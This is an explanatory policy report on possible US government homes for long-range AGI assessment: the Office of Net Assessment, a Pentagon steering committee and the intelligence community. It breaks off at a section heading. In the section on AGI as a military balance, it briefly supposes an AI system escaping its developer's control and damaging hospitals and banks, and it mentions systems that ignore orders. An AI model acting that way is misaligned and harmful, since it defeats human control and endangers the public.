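# Where the US Government Could House Long-Range Assessment of AGI

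## What a long-range AGI assessment is and what its home must provide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A long-range AGI assessment is a judgment, looking several years ahead, of whether and how such systems might arrive and how they would affect a country's power and safety. Several US agencies already test AI models, watch foreign AI programs or buy AI for their own use. Long-range assessment has no obvious permanent home, but at least five parts of the government could plausibly take it on, including one that does not yet exist.

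The Pentagon set up the Office of Net Assessment (ONA) in 1973 to do long-range analysis of rivals. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it disestablished and asked for a plan to rebuild it. The intelligence community is the group of agencies that collect and analyze secret information about foreign powers, coordinated by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. The Energy Department's national laboratories are government research sites with long experience of large computers and classified science, and some of them design nuclear weapons. The remaining candidate is a new body that Congress or the president would create for the purpose. It would outlast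 a temporary group such as the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that must report to President Trump within 120 days of its announcement in October 2026, according to Eastern Eye.

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the Trump administration, also proposes a candidate not listed here, the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats. The bureau works closely with the department's intelligence arm, so much of the case for it resembles the case for the intelligence community.

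### AGI, "super intelligence" and net assessment

Depending on which definition of AGI it adopts, a government could conclude that AGI has arrived years earlier or later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) collects several definitions from a forum that the federation held in the US Capitol on September 18, 2025, with about 80 people from government, industry and research. OpenAI describes AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Oliver Stephenson, who wrote the forum's background papers, defines it as AI that can perform the broad majority of economically valuable cognitive tasks, including AI research, as well as a skilled person. Researchers at Google DeepMind use several levels instead of a single threshold. In their scheme, a "competent" system performs like the median adult, an "expert" one like the 90th percentile,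 and a "virtuoso" like the 99th. One speaker at the forum cared only whether a system could "automate the process of automation", meaning speed up AI research.

The official vocabulary became harder to follow on September 29, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, explains that agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order does not change statutes or require agencies to revise earlier regulations or contracts. The new term covers whatever the existing legal definition of AI covers, including software that steers a Mars rover. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarizes that definition as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward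 goals that people set. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that significantly exceeds human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, a period that ended in late November, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact.

Office names have changed along with the vocabulary. Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its report quotes the Pentagon's own release, which mentions a new web domain and logo. Nothing in the announcement gives the office the job of forecasting AGI, though the new name might suggest it.

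Net assessment, an older term with a narrower meaning, is a long-range comparison of rival powers. It weighs both sides' strengths, weaknesses and trends together to diagnose the competition, without prescribing policy. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the original task of the Office of Net Assessment (ONA) as reporting to the secretary of defense on the state and trends of the military competition with the Soviet Union, where the United States had an advantage or disadvantage, and where problems and opportunities were likely to come from.

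Net assessment suits AI because the two main rivals may be pursuing different goals. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists forum said that US companies emphasize frontier breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading good-enough AI through existing industries, with a target of 90 percent adoption across the economy by 2030. A ranking of models would measure only progress at the frontier. Analysts conducting a net assessment would have to judge which effort matters more for national power, and over what period.

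An AGI assessment function is a standing staff that judges where advanced AI is heading over several years and what that means for the country. For example, the staff might be asked whether AI systems could do most AI research within three years, and how that would change the US position against China. Answering the first part requires forecasting technology that is mostly American and privately held, and answering the second requires a net assessment of the United States and China.

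### Four activities that look similar

Much of the government's existing AI work is related to long-range AGI assessment but doesn't provide it. The closest is capability evaluation, which tests a particular existing model and can establish, for example, that it finds software flaws or helps with weapons design. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Evaluators can use that time to find out what a finished model can do, but they will learn little about the models two or three generations later, which are the subject of a long-range assessment.

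Intelligence agencies estimate what foreign powers have and intend. An estimate of China's AI plans would cover only one side of the comparison, and the American side is unusually hard to fill in for AI because private companies, not the government, hold the facts. Standards bodies set out how developers or agencies should measure or secure a system, but they don't forecast when a more capable one will appear. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, describes its AI work on a page now titled *Super intelligence* as research, testing, guidelines and the adoption of good practice. Regulators issue binding rules. An assessment staff has no such power, and its access to companies may well depend on their believing that it never will.

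These are different kinds of work, but one agency could do several of them. The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to be a technical strike team for other agencies, a bridge to industry, a standards organization and a "frontier analysis unit". Only the frontier analysis unit would do the assessment. The Federation of American Scientists would separate the work more sharply. Its proposed coordination hub, partly modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center, would handle situational awareness and contingency planning and leave standards and technical evaluation to existing institutions.

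### Whether the government needs one

The best-developed argument for long-range assessment comes from the America First Policy Institute. AI companies in the United States have run short of electricity, and the institute contends that a small office could have seen this coming. By 2020 researchers had formulated "scaling laws", which describe how AI models improve in a regular way as developers train them with more computing power. Companies that trusted those laws would keep building larger systems, which need more chips, as well as power and buildings for those chips. On the institute's account, anyone who extended the published trends could have predicted the strain on energy supply by 2022. The government could then have begun clearing obstacles to new supply years sooner, but it had no staff with the mandate or the technical capacity to do so.

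This example looks stronger in hindsight because the institute picks a trend that held and does not list the trends that a similar office would have extended with equal confidence and got wrong. The office would also have had to guess that investors would pay for the growth. But much of the information was public, which makes the example more persuasive. Outside researchers, including Epoch AI, were already publishing on trends in machine learning. The government lacked someone whose job was to read such work, judge it and report the conclusions to officials who deal with power supply.

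Participants in a Federation of American Scientists forum thought that the academic tests developers usually use to measure AI are poor guides to strategic risk, and they proposed warning signs that a government could watch for instead. These include the ability to automate a substantial part of research and development, work autonomously on long tasks, and contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. They also suggested monitoring for increased bioweapons activity as AI improves. Somebody has to define such signs precisely, collect the evidence and decide when a system has met one, but participants described current government efforts as fragmented and focused mostly on today's systems. Their broad agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because the forum's partner and funder was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The complaint about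 fragmentation is more credible because the America First Policy Institute, which wants to speed up AI, makes much the same complaint.

Some people doubt that AGI is a fit subject for official study. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI "not a super useful term", and the forum's record includes the view that the concept is too incoherent, or the prospect too distant, to deserve policymakers' sustained attention now. Participants conceded that forecasts of AGI's arrival have a poor history, partly because the definition kept shifting. A related view is that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to steam power or electricity, that will spread through the economy gradually. If so, there may be no arrival of AGI to assess, and an office with AGI in its title would be under steady pressure to find one anyway.

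The office can avoid most of the difficulty of defining AGI by not relying on the term. The question about AI research does not use it. An analyst can define "most AI research" by, for instance, listing the tasks a research team performs and counting how many an AI system completes without help. People who disagree about AGI can still agree on the count. The forum's participants recommended this approach when they asked for definitions based on capabilities.

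The objection that timing is uncertain is harder to answer. Participants rightly argued that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning, but officials can write contingency plans and run wargames without a forecast. A staff of forecasters is worth having only if some of the evidence narrows the range of outcomes early enough for officials to act. Some evidence does, because power plants and chip factories take years to build, so analysts in 2026 can partly foresee the limits on computing in 2029. They have much more trouble foreseeing whether more computing will yield systems that can choose good research problems. A sound assessment would therefore give a range and name the observations that would change it.

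People who see AI as a "normal technology" also have a use for the same staff. Stephenson points out in his background papers that imminent AGI would call for something like nuclear policy, with safeguards against misuse and efforts to manage a race among powers, whereas slow diffusion would call for industry regulation and help for workers. Measures that are essential on one path may be unnecessary or counterproductive on the other, so a government that does not know which path it is on needs some way to tell.

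### What the question requires

An answer to the question about AI research and China would draw on at least six inputs.

| Input | Who holds it | What it would tell an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Results from unreleased models | AI companies | How far the frontier lies beyond what outsiders can test |
| Computing plans | AI companies and their suppliers | How much larger training runs could become in three years |
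| Share of research already automated | AI companies | Where the forecast starts, and how steeply it rises |
| State of Chinese developers | Chinese companies, US intelligence agencies, testers of public models | The size of the gap, and whether it is closing |
| Chip supply | Chipmakers, export officials, intelligence agencies | How fast Chinese developers could follow a US breakthrough |
| Security of model files | AI companies, counterintelligence agencies | Whether a US lead would survive theft |

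The most obvious requirement is access to company data. Results from unreleased models, detailed computing plans and records of how much research AI already does are proprietary information, which is protected by commercial law but not classified. Some companies publish measures of automated research, but each chooses its own metric. The America First Policy Institute proposes that companies send CAISI voluntary, confidential reports on where AI development is heading. Companies would include only what they were willing to share, so any home for the assessment has to show either that companies would trust it or that it could get the facts another way.

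The home also needs technical staff who can judge the information they receive. If a company reports that an AI system now writes most of its code, staff would need to find out how much of the company's research is coding, whether the system does only the easy work, and whether the remaining work limits the pace of research. Only people who have done such research are likely to know which follow-up questions to ask, and AI companies compete to hire them. The institute puts the 2025 ceiling of the government's main pay scale at $195,200, compared with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies.

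The assessment's home must be able to store both company and government secrets, because three of the inputs mix the two. One is chip supply. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer that faces allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China. US intelligence officials have reportedly concluded that one of its former executives was a Chinese intelligence asset. An analyst counting the chips available to Chinese developers would want to compare a private firm's sales records with the intelligence file. The same problem is more acute for trained models. A model is a set of files, and a rival who copied them could obtain years of work in an afternoon. To judge that risk, the staff would need to know how a company guards its files, which the company will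 not want to publish, and who is trying to steal them, which the intelligence agencies will not want to tell the company in full.

The last requirement is policy reach, an office's ability to get its findings read and used by the people who decide budgets, controls and strategy. The inputs, most of which government can influence, help show who those people are. Chip supply depends partly on export controls, computing plans on permits and power, and the safety of model files on security requirements and counterintelligence. No single department controls all of these. The America First Policy Institute therefore wants a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to go to the national security adviser, the Director of National Intelligence, cabinet secretaries and the leaders of congressional committees. ONA had fewer readers and reached them more directly. According to CNAS, it sent its findings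 straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that the bureaucracy could not block them or water them down.

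## The case for the Office of Net Assessment and the Pentagon

Of the five candidates, ONA has the most experience with long-range assessment, about half a century. But it has been closed and partly revived since March 2025, and its standing is uncertain. Congress has meanwhile required by law that a committee of senior Pentagon officials study AGI, though the committee has no staff of its own. Anyone who wants the Defense Department to do the work has to consider both bodies.

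### How the office worked

Defense Directive 5111.11, a standing Pentagon order, defined the director's job. As the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office paraphrases it in *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), the director was to develop net assessments comparing the standing, trends and future prospects of US "military capabilities and military potential" with those of other countries, in order to identify emerging or future threats and opportunities. The word "potential" matters for AI. Capabilities are the forces a country has today, while potential plausibly covers whatever would let it field better ones later, such as factories, scientists or computing power. It would include a rival's progress toward AGI without any change to the directive.

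As a principal staff assistant, the director answered directly to the secretary and deputy secretary, not to one of the under secretaries who run the Pentagon's large branches. Only two people held the post permanently. Andrew Marshall, the founder, served from 1973 to 2015, and James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, served from 2015 until the closure. Their analysts worked on threats and trends that could matter 20 to 30 years ahead, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. An AGI assessment needs a shorter horizon, but the office had some room to adapt. Ashton Carter, the defense secretary when Baker took over, reportedly wanted it to assess near-term threats as well.

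The office had a staff of about a dozen civilians and military officers. It cost $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Because the staff was too small to research everything itself, it paid outside experts for studies. It also conducted thousands of war games over the decades, often with the military services or think tanks. In a war game, players take opposing sides and make decisions as an imagined conflict unfolds, so that analysts can see how a weapon or plan might change the other side's choices. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote in 2019 that many of the resulting products were highly classified and that some went to only one or two readers.

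For an AGI assessment, the staff might commission one study of China's chip supply and another of how quickly Chinese factories and military units adopt AI models that are good enough but not the best. They could then run the same war game twice, giving the United States a two-year lead in automated AI research the first time and a three-month lead the second, to find out how large a lead must be before it changes what either government is willing to risk. The staff would write the final comparison themselves. This approach suits a technical subject because the office can contract for expertise it could not afford to employ, but the staff must know enough to choose good contractors and recognize a poor study.

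In practice the office promoted plans as well as diagnosing problems. Its staff championed Air-Sea Battle, a concept for a war with China that would open with stealthy US bombers and submarines destroying Chinese long-range surveillance radar. Analysts who promote a plan gain an interest in forecasts that favor it. The same could happen with AGI if the office became known for one answer, such as racing to build it first.

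### What its defenders claim

Andrew Krepinevich, a former staff member, defends the office in a Foreign Affairs article that CNAS also carries. He recalls that in the 1990s the conventional wisdom in Washington was that China would become a responsible partner once it had fully joined the international community. ONA's analysts closely studied the Chinese leadership and concluded that it meant to build the capabilities to overturn the US-led order. Krepinevich connects this conclusion to the habits Marshall taught. Marshall told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of whatever most people believed, and said their job was to inform readers, not please them.

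Thomas Mahnken, a former senior Pentagon strategist, told the New York Times that "we're in a period that looks a lot like the Cold War" and that the Pentagon was giving up the Office of Net Assessment, which had helped its leaders through that conflict. Senator Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the closure "shortsighted" for much the same reason.

The defenders' argument has two parts when applied to AGI. The first is that ONA had expertise in net assessment. Krepinevich describes net assessment as a form of strategic planning unique to the office, where Marshall developed it over four decades. Analysts elsewhere in government could learn to compare rivals that are pursuing different goals in AI, but they would start without ONA's experience.

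The second part, the office's freedom to be contrarian, matters more. The Pentagon's leaders want to adopt AI as fast as possible, but an analyst there might conclude that AGI is far off, that the largest models add little to military power, or that China's slower approach is working better. The analyst has to be able to report such a conclusion to the secretary. ONA did not buy, build or operate AI, so its staff had no program to protect. It also took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to attempt. Forecasting AGI is high-risk because it has a good chance of producing nothing that a commander can use.

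The evidence for the office's foresight is weaker than the argument for its design. A former insider chose the China example as a success, and like the America First Policy Institute's example of the power shortage, it comes without a list of failures. So much of the office's work is secret that outsiders cannot count how often it was right or wrong. Krepinevich and Mahnken have both led the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, and think tanks were probably among those hurt when the Pentagon cancelled ONA's contracts. None of this shows that they are wrong about China, but the claim that the office has foresight rests largely on that one well-known case.

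AGI also differs from the Soviet problem in who holds the evidence about the American side. When Marshall's staff studied the military balance with Moscow, that evidence belonged to their own department, and they could ask the Army and the Navy for it. For AGI, it belongs to private companies, which weakens the comparison. The Pentagon's relations with one of the leading companies, Anthropic, deteriorated in February 2026 in a dispute over contract terms.

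### Abolition and partial return

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had pursued the office since 2019, when he began asking for records of its contracts with the professor Stefan Halper. Baker answered at least two of his letters in 2020, according to the notes to a further letter that Grassley (2025) sent Hegseth on February 7. In it, he questioned whether the office was still necessary and asked for the last decade of its contracts. He also asked how many formal net assessments it had completed since 2007 (Chuck Grassley's office, *Grassley Digs into Waste, Fraud and Abuse at DOD’s Office of Net Assessment*). The last request was the most damaging, because a small number would suggest that the office had drifted from its purpose and become a source of money for outside studies. The request is not evidence that the number is small, but because the office works in secret, it has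 little to show in its own defense.

Other critics complained that the staff too often ignored the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favor of distant threats. That complaint matters less here, because a long-range office is meant to look beyond current wars, but it does explain why ONA had few supporters among officials with urgent problems.

Hegseth signed the order on March 13, 2025. He reassigned the civilian staff within the department, sent the military officers back to their services and told the Pentagon's top acquisition official to end the office's contracts. He also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. A Pentagon spokesman said that the department remained committed to forward-looking strategic assessment. Grassley praised the closure. He had recommended it to Hegseth in person that January, before Hegseth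 took office, according to the senator's office in *Grassley Praises President Trump’s Move to Shutter DOD’s Office of Net Assessment*.

RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concludes that the Pentagon closed ONA at least partly for political reasons, and not only because of waste. It cites a March 14 post in which a Pentagon social media account accused ONA of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". If that is right, better accounting would not have saved the office.

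On October 24, 2025, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in reduced form, with a smaller budget ("Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment"). But the Pentagon historians' list of key officials, current to June 2026, places Net Assessment in a chapter on former and disestablished positions. According to the entry, Hegseth abolished both the office and the director's post on March 13, 2025. The entry does not mention a restoration, and the list includes no current director of net assessment.

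Both accounts can be true. The historians record senior posts and state that their list is not comprehensive, so a small office could have returned under a head too junior for them to include. The same chapter contains the Pentagon's privacy and civil liberties post, which Hegseth demoted from principal staff assistant in October 2025, so a post can appear there because it lost rank. Most likely, an office of that name exists again, but the director's old position, with its direct access to the secretary, does not. The office's current chain of command and staff size remain unclear, and a decision to assign it AGI assessment would have to settle both first.

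The budget shows that the Pentagon still planned to fund ONA's technology research while the office was closed, but it doesn't show how much the restored office has to spend. ONA's line for technology and resource analysis received $2.9 million for fiscal 2025, according to HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a page in a commercial database of federal spending. The administration requested $3.5 million for fiscal 2026 in a budget it released on June 30, 2025, after the closure and before the revival. The planned work included possible revolutionary advances in the biosciences and new studies in "information-related areas". This line is only part of the office's funding, and it has ranged from nothing to $4.9 million since 2014.

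For an AGI assessment, the loss of people may matter more than the loss of money. If net assessment was as specific to this office as Krepinevich claims, Hegseth broke up the group that knew how to do it when he dispersed a dozen analysts and ended their contracts. A restored office would need years to rebuild that experience unless the same people return.

The closure also showed the risk of serving one powerful reader, since a secretary who protects an office from the bureaucracy can also abolish it with a memo. ONA's influence often depended on personal ties. Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary in the early 2000s, relied heavily on Marshall for ideas about fast, precise warfare. Defense Daily's *Forbes Concerned OSD Restricting Office Of Net Assessment’s Role* describes an episode before the closure, when Representative Randy Forbes worried that the secretary's own staff was restricting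 ONA to stop it from questioning the military's direction. Hegseth went further by closing ONA, and two months later he cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to 30 civilian positions, according to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025).

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

On July 31, 2025, while ONA was closed, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. House and Senate negotiators changed the committee's name and other parts of the proposal, then put it into the annual defense policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The enacted provision is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

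| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Technology | The current trajectory of AI and technologies that would support AGI | The forecast trajectory, over several time horizons |
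| Adversaries | Their progress toward AGI | Their uses of AI in general, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Safeguards | Ethical and policy guardrails | Also technical guardrails, human override and prevention of misuse |
| Resources | Includes purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for money, people and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

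The new wording on technology gives the committee a role close to AGI assessment. Its members must analyze where AI is going over more than one period. They must cover frontier models, "agentic" software that carries out tasks with little supervision, chips that imitate nerve cells, and the infrastructure that future systems will need. They must also assess how adversaries' technology, operations and military doctrine might develop, and propose ways to counter hostile uses of AGI. These duties would produce most of the material needed for a net assessment of the United States and China, but the act does not require the committee to combine it into one.

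Because the provision doesn't define AGI, the committee can choose its own definition. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, published before the provision passed, used IBM's definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds people "across any task". Rounds's bill set a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". A committee that adopted IBM's definition could place AGI much further in the future while agreeing with Rounds on the technical facts.

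Section 1535 names thirteen posts, with the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries (for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget) and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add representatives of the military departments, innovation centers and other parts of the Pentagon. The list does not include the under secretary for policy, whose branch deals with strategy and China, or anyone from net assessment.

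Hegseth had until April 1, 2026 to set the committee up, and in March Senator Jim Banks asked him for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027, in an unclassified report that may have a classified annex, and must publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027. It is uncertain whether the committee has ever met. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary on the act by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the department had established the committee or held a meeting. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step, or to publish any document before the report, so silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

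### Senior officials or permanent analysts

The committee's advantage over ONA is that its members control much of what an AGI assessment might recommend changing, whereas Marshall and Baker could only persuade. If the committee concluded that the military needed far more computing capacity by 2030, the comptroller and the acquisition chief would already have taken part in reaching that conclusion. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to force action on software modernization and autonomous systems.

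They also describe how such a committee fails. Members with full schedules send subordinates, who draft a report that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. Section 1535 makes this easy because it provides no dedicated staff or money. It also requires little beyond the quarterly meetings and the report, so the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. In four meetings, thirteen officials could settle a policy based on work that analysts had already done, but they could not do that work themselves.

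A permanent staff can also keep a record of its forecasts and learn from the errors. Suppose the report of January 2027 estimates that AI systems will do most AI research within three years. The estimate would come due in early 2030, two years after the committee expires, and nobody would have the job of checking it and using any errors to improve the next one. ONA's two long-serving directors gave it continuity, although the secrecy of its work makes it hard to know how well they used it.

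Members of the committee also have programs to defend. A finding that autonomous drones will soon make some aircraft obsolete, for example, would come before the vice chief of the Air Force. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has a similar conflict. Hegseth put him in charge of the department's innovation offices in a memo of January 9, 2026. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the memo also makes him responsible for advising the secretary on whether the United States is gaining an advantage in the global technology competition, which is close to a question for net assessment. But Michael also directs the research agencies and purchasing programs that are supposed to produce that advantage, so he would be judging the results of his own work. The memo also replaced three oversight groups with a single "Action Group" under him, Breaking Defense reported.

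The chief digital and AI officer's organization, now called the Super Intelligence Office, belongs to Michael's group and is an even less likely home. It deploys AI across the department and houses the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and battlefield awareness. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's redesigned website lists only two leaders and that an anonymous insider said several other senior jobs were unfilled. Another section of the defense act gives the same official a team to evaluate the capabilities of AI models the department uses, but on a slow timetable, with a common framework due in June 2027 and assessments of major systems due by January 2028.

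The most promising arrangement inside the Pentagon would combine the two main candidates, the restored ONA and the steering committee. Hegseth could add an ONA representative to the committee under the clause that lets him include other parts of the department. ONA's analysts would prepare the forecasts and the comparison with China, and the committee would decide how to act on them. This would require no new law until the committee's authority expires at the end of 2027. But ONA would need enough analysts, and a rule that its papers reach the secretary even when the committee dislikes them. Without that rule, the office would become the committee's staff and lose the independence that makes it useful.

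### AGI as a military balance

The main objection to any Pentagon home is that defense analysts would treat AGI as a military competition and miss its dangers to civilians, including accidents. The directive gives this objection some support by calling for comparisons of military capabilities and potential. So do the views of the department's current leadership. In an AI strategy memo, also dated January 9, Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Analysts working for a secretary with that view would need courage to report that poor alignment was the larger threat.

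Defenders of the Pentagon can reasonably reply that a net assessment has to count weaknesses on both sides, and that unreliable AI is a military weakness. If the United States put a system that sometimes ignores orders into its command networks, an honest comparison would have to count that as a US weakness. ONA's interest in the biosciences shows that it took a broad view of what counts as a military subject. Congress has also written some of these concerns into law. Section 1535 directs the committee to consider how people could override AI and how to prevent its misuse, and a neighboring section directs the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks.

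The reply works only for accidents that would weaken one side more than the other. A disaster that hurt the United States and China equally would not change the gap between them, which is what a comparison measures. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and damaged hospitals and banks in both countries might therefore barely affect an assessment of the military balance, however many people it harmed. Large job losses would count only through their effects on recruitment or defense budgets.

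A revised directive could correct part of this by requiring the analysts to report absolute harm to the United States as well as its position relative to China. But their assessments would still go to the secretary of defense, who can secure military networks and pay for more reliable weapons but does not run the bank regulators, approve power plants or pay unemployment benefits.

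## The case for the intelligence community

Unlike the Pentagon's analysts, the US intelligence agencies write for the president. Their most formal joint judgment on a question, a National Intelligence Estimate, also goes to other senior policymakers and the two intelligence committees in Congress. Supporters of housing AGI assessment in these agencies can point to the method behind the estimates and to what the agencies can secretly learn about foreign AI programs. But the agencies study foreign activity, while the leading AI programs are American, and in 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence closed the unit that did its longest-range forecasting.

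### How the agencies write an estimate

The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a group of senior analysts and outside experts within ODNI, runs the process for producing National Intelligence Estimates. A senior executive branch official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee can request an estimate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. The NIC can also propose one, and the Director of National Intelligence must authorize it. Congress wrote a request for an estimate on Iran's nuclear program into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2007, and it could do the same for AGI.

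One of the council's officers then prepares the terms of reference, a paper that defines the key questions, divides up the drafting and sets a schedule. The officer could avoid a dispute over how to define AGI by asking how much of their AI research Chinese developers will have automated by the end of 2029. The agencies comment on the paper before drafting begins, so they can object to a badly chosen question.

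Several analysts from different agencies usually write the first draft, according to *National Intelligence Estimates*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center. They draw on informants, intercepted communications, satellite images and foreign publications. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes the later steps. Senior officials from all the agencies negotiate over the draft, which can take a long time, and then the agency heads and the director formally consider it. If an agency still disagrees, the council can include its view in the text or in a footnote. The main conclusions are the director's official position.

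Recorded dissents would be useful in assessing AGI because experts disagree about causes as well as dates. Suppose one agency thinks a shortage of advanced chips will hold Chinese developers back until 2033, while another thinks those developers will learn to use fewer chips and catch up by 2028. A compromise date of 2030 would hide the most useful fact for a policymaker, which is that export controls matter a great deal on the first view and much less on the second.

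The process also has well-known faults. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of central intelligence who had been in charge of the process, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that estimates take a long time and that negotiation weakens their judgments. In 2004, senior intelligence officials reviewing the work on Iraq found that estimates rarely contained new analysis. Drafters usually compiled their own earlier work and took in little informed opinion from outside. The lack of outside opinion would do more damage in an AGI assessment than in most estimates, since most of the people who understand the technology work outside the government.

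### Rules for expressing uncertainty

Past failure did much to shape the agencies' standards for analysis. In October 2002 they gave Congress an estimate, written in about four weeks, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Significant parts of the estimate were wrong. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the analysts relied on widely accepted judgments and a small number of human sources, some of them mistaken, and did not make clear how ambiguous the evidence was. A law passed in 2004 then required ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. ODNI issued its standards in 2007 and most recently reapproved them in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, an official web page.

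ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine rules of good practice. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. They must also address their readers' needs, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgments, be as accurate as possible, and use charts or images where these help.

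Under the rule on uncertainty, analysts who state how likely something is must use terms from one of two fixed sets, and each term stands for a range of probabilities.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
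| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level, unlike a probability, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. Analysts are not allowed to put the two in the same sentence. For example, they might write that Chinese developers are unlikely to automate most of their AI research by the end of 2029, meaning a chance of 20 to 45 percent. In the next sentence they might say that they have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on a few companies' public claims. An official who saw only the probability would think the agencies knew more than they did.

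Other parts of the directive suit a subject on which forecasters have often been wrong. Under it, analysts should name the observations that would change a judgment, and they should not avoid hard questions to reduce the risk of error. When they return to a subject, they must say whether their view has changed and why. A yearly AGI estimate written under these rules would leave a record that later analysts could check. The Pentagon's steering committee is temporary and cannot keep such a record after 2027. Analysts who see bias or political pressure can also complain in confidence to an ombuds, an independent official within ODNI.

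### What secret sources would add

Outsiders can test only the AI models that Chinese companies publish. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, an article in the national security publication The Cipher Brief, cites estimates that openly available Chinese models trail the best American systems by about three to seven months. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted in the article, warns that the true gap may be smaller or larger because China also operates models that are not public. An informant inside a Chinese company, or an intercepted message about its next training run, could narrow that range.

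Secret sources would help much less with the rest of the assessment. The Congressional Research Service finds intelligence estimates most valuable when they depend on sensitive collection or on trends that outside experts know little about. On broad subjects, such as China's evolution over 20 years, they may be no better than the work of leading academics. An AGI assessment contains both kinds of question. Secret sources could reveal how many smuggled chips China has, but not whether more computing power will produce systems that can choose good research problems, because nobody knows that yet.

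The agencies could still settle many of the facts that other officials argue about. During the Cold War, estimates of Soviet strategic forces gave the government an agreed set of figures, which officials used to plan US forces and negotiate arms control treaties. An agreed estimate of the computing power available to Chinese developers could likewise give the officials who control chip exports and those who plan US power supply the same numbers to work from, even if they disagreed about policy.

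### The forecasting unit that ODNI closed

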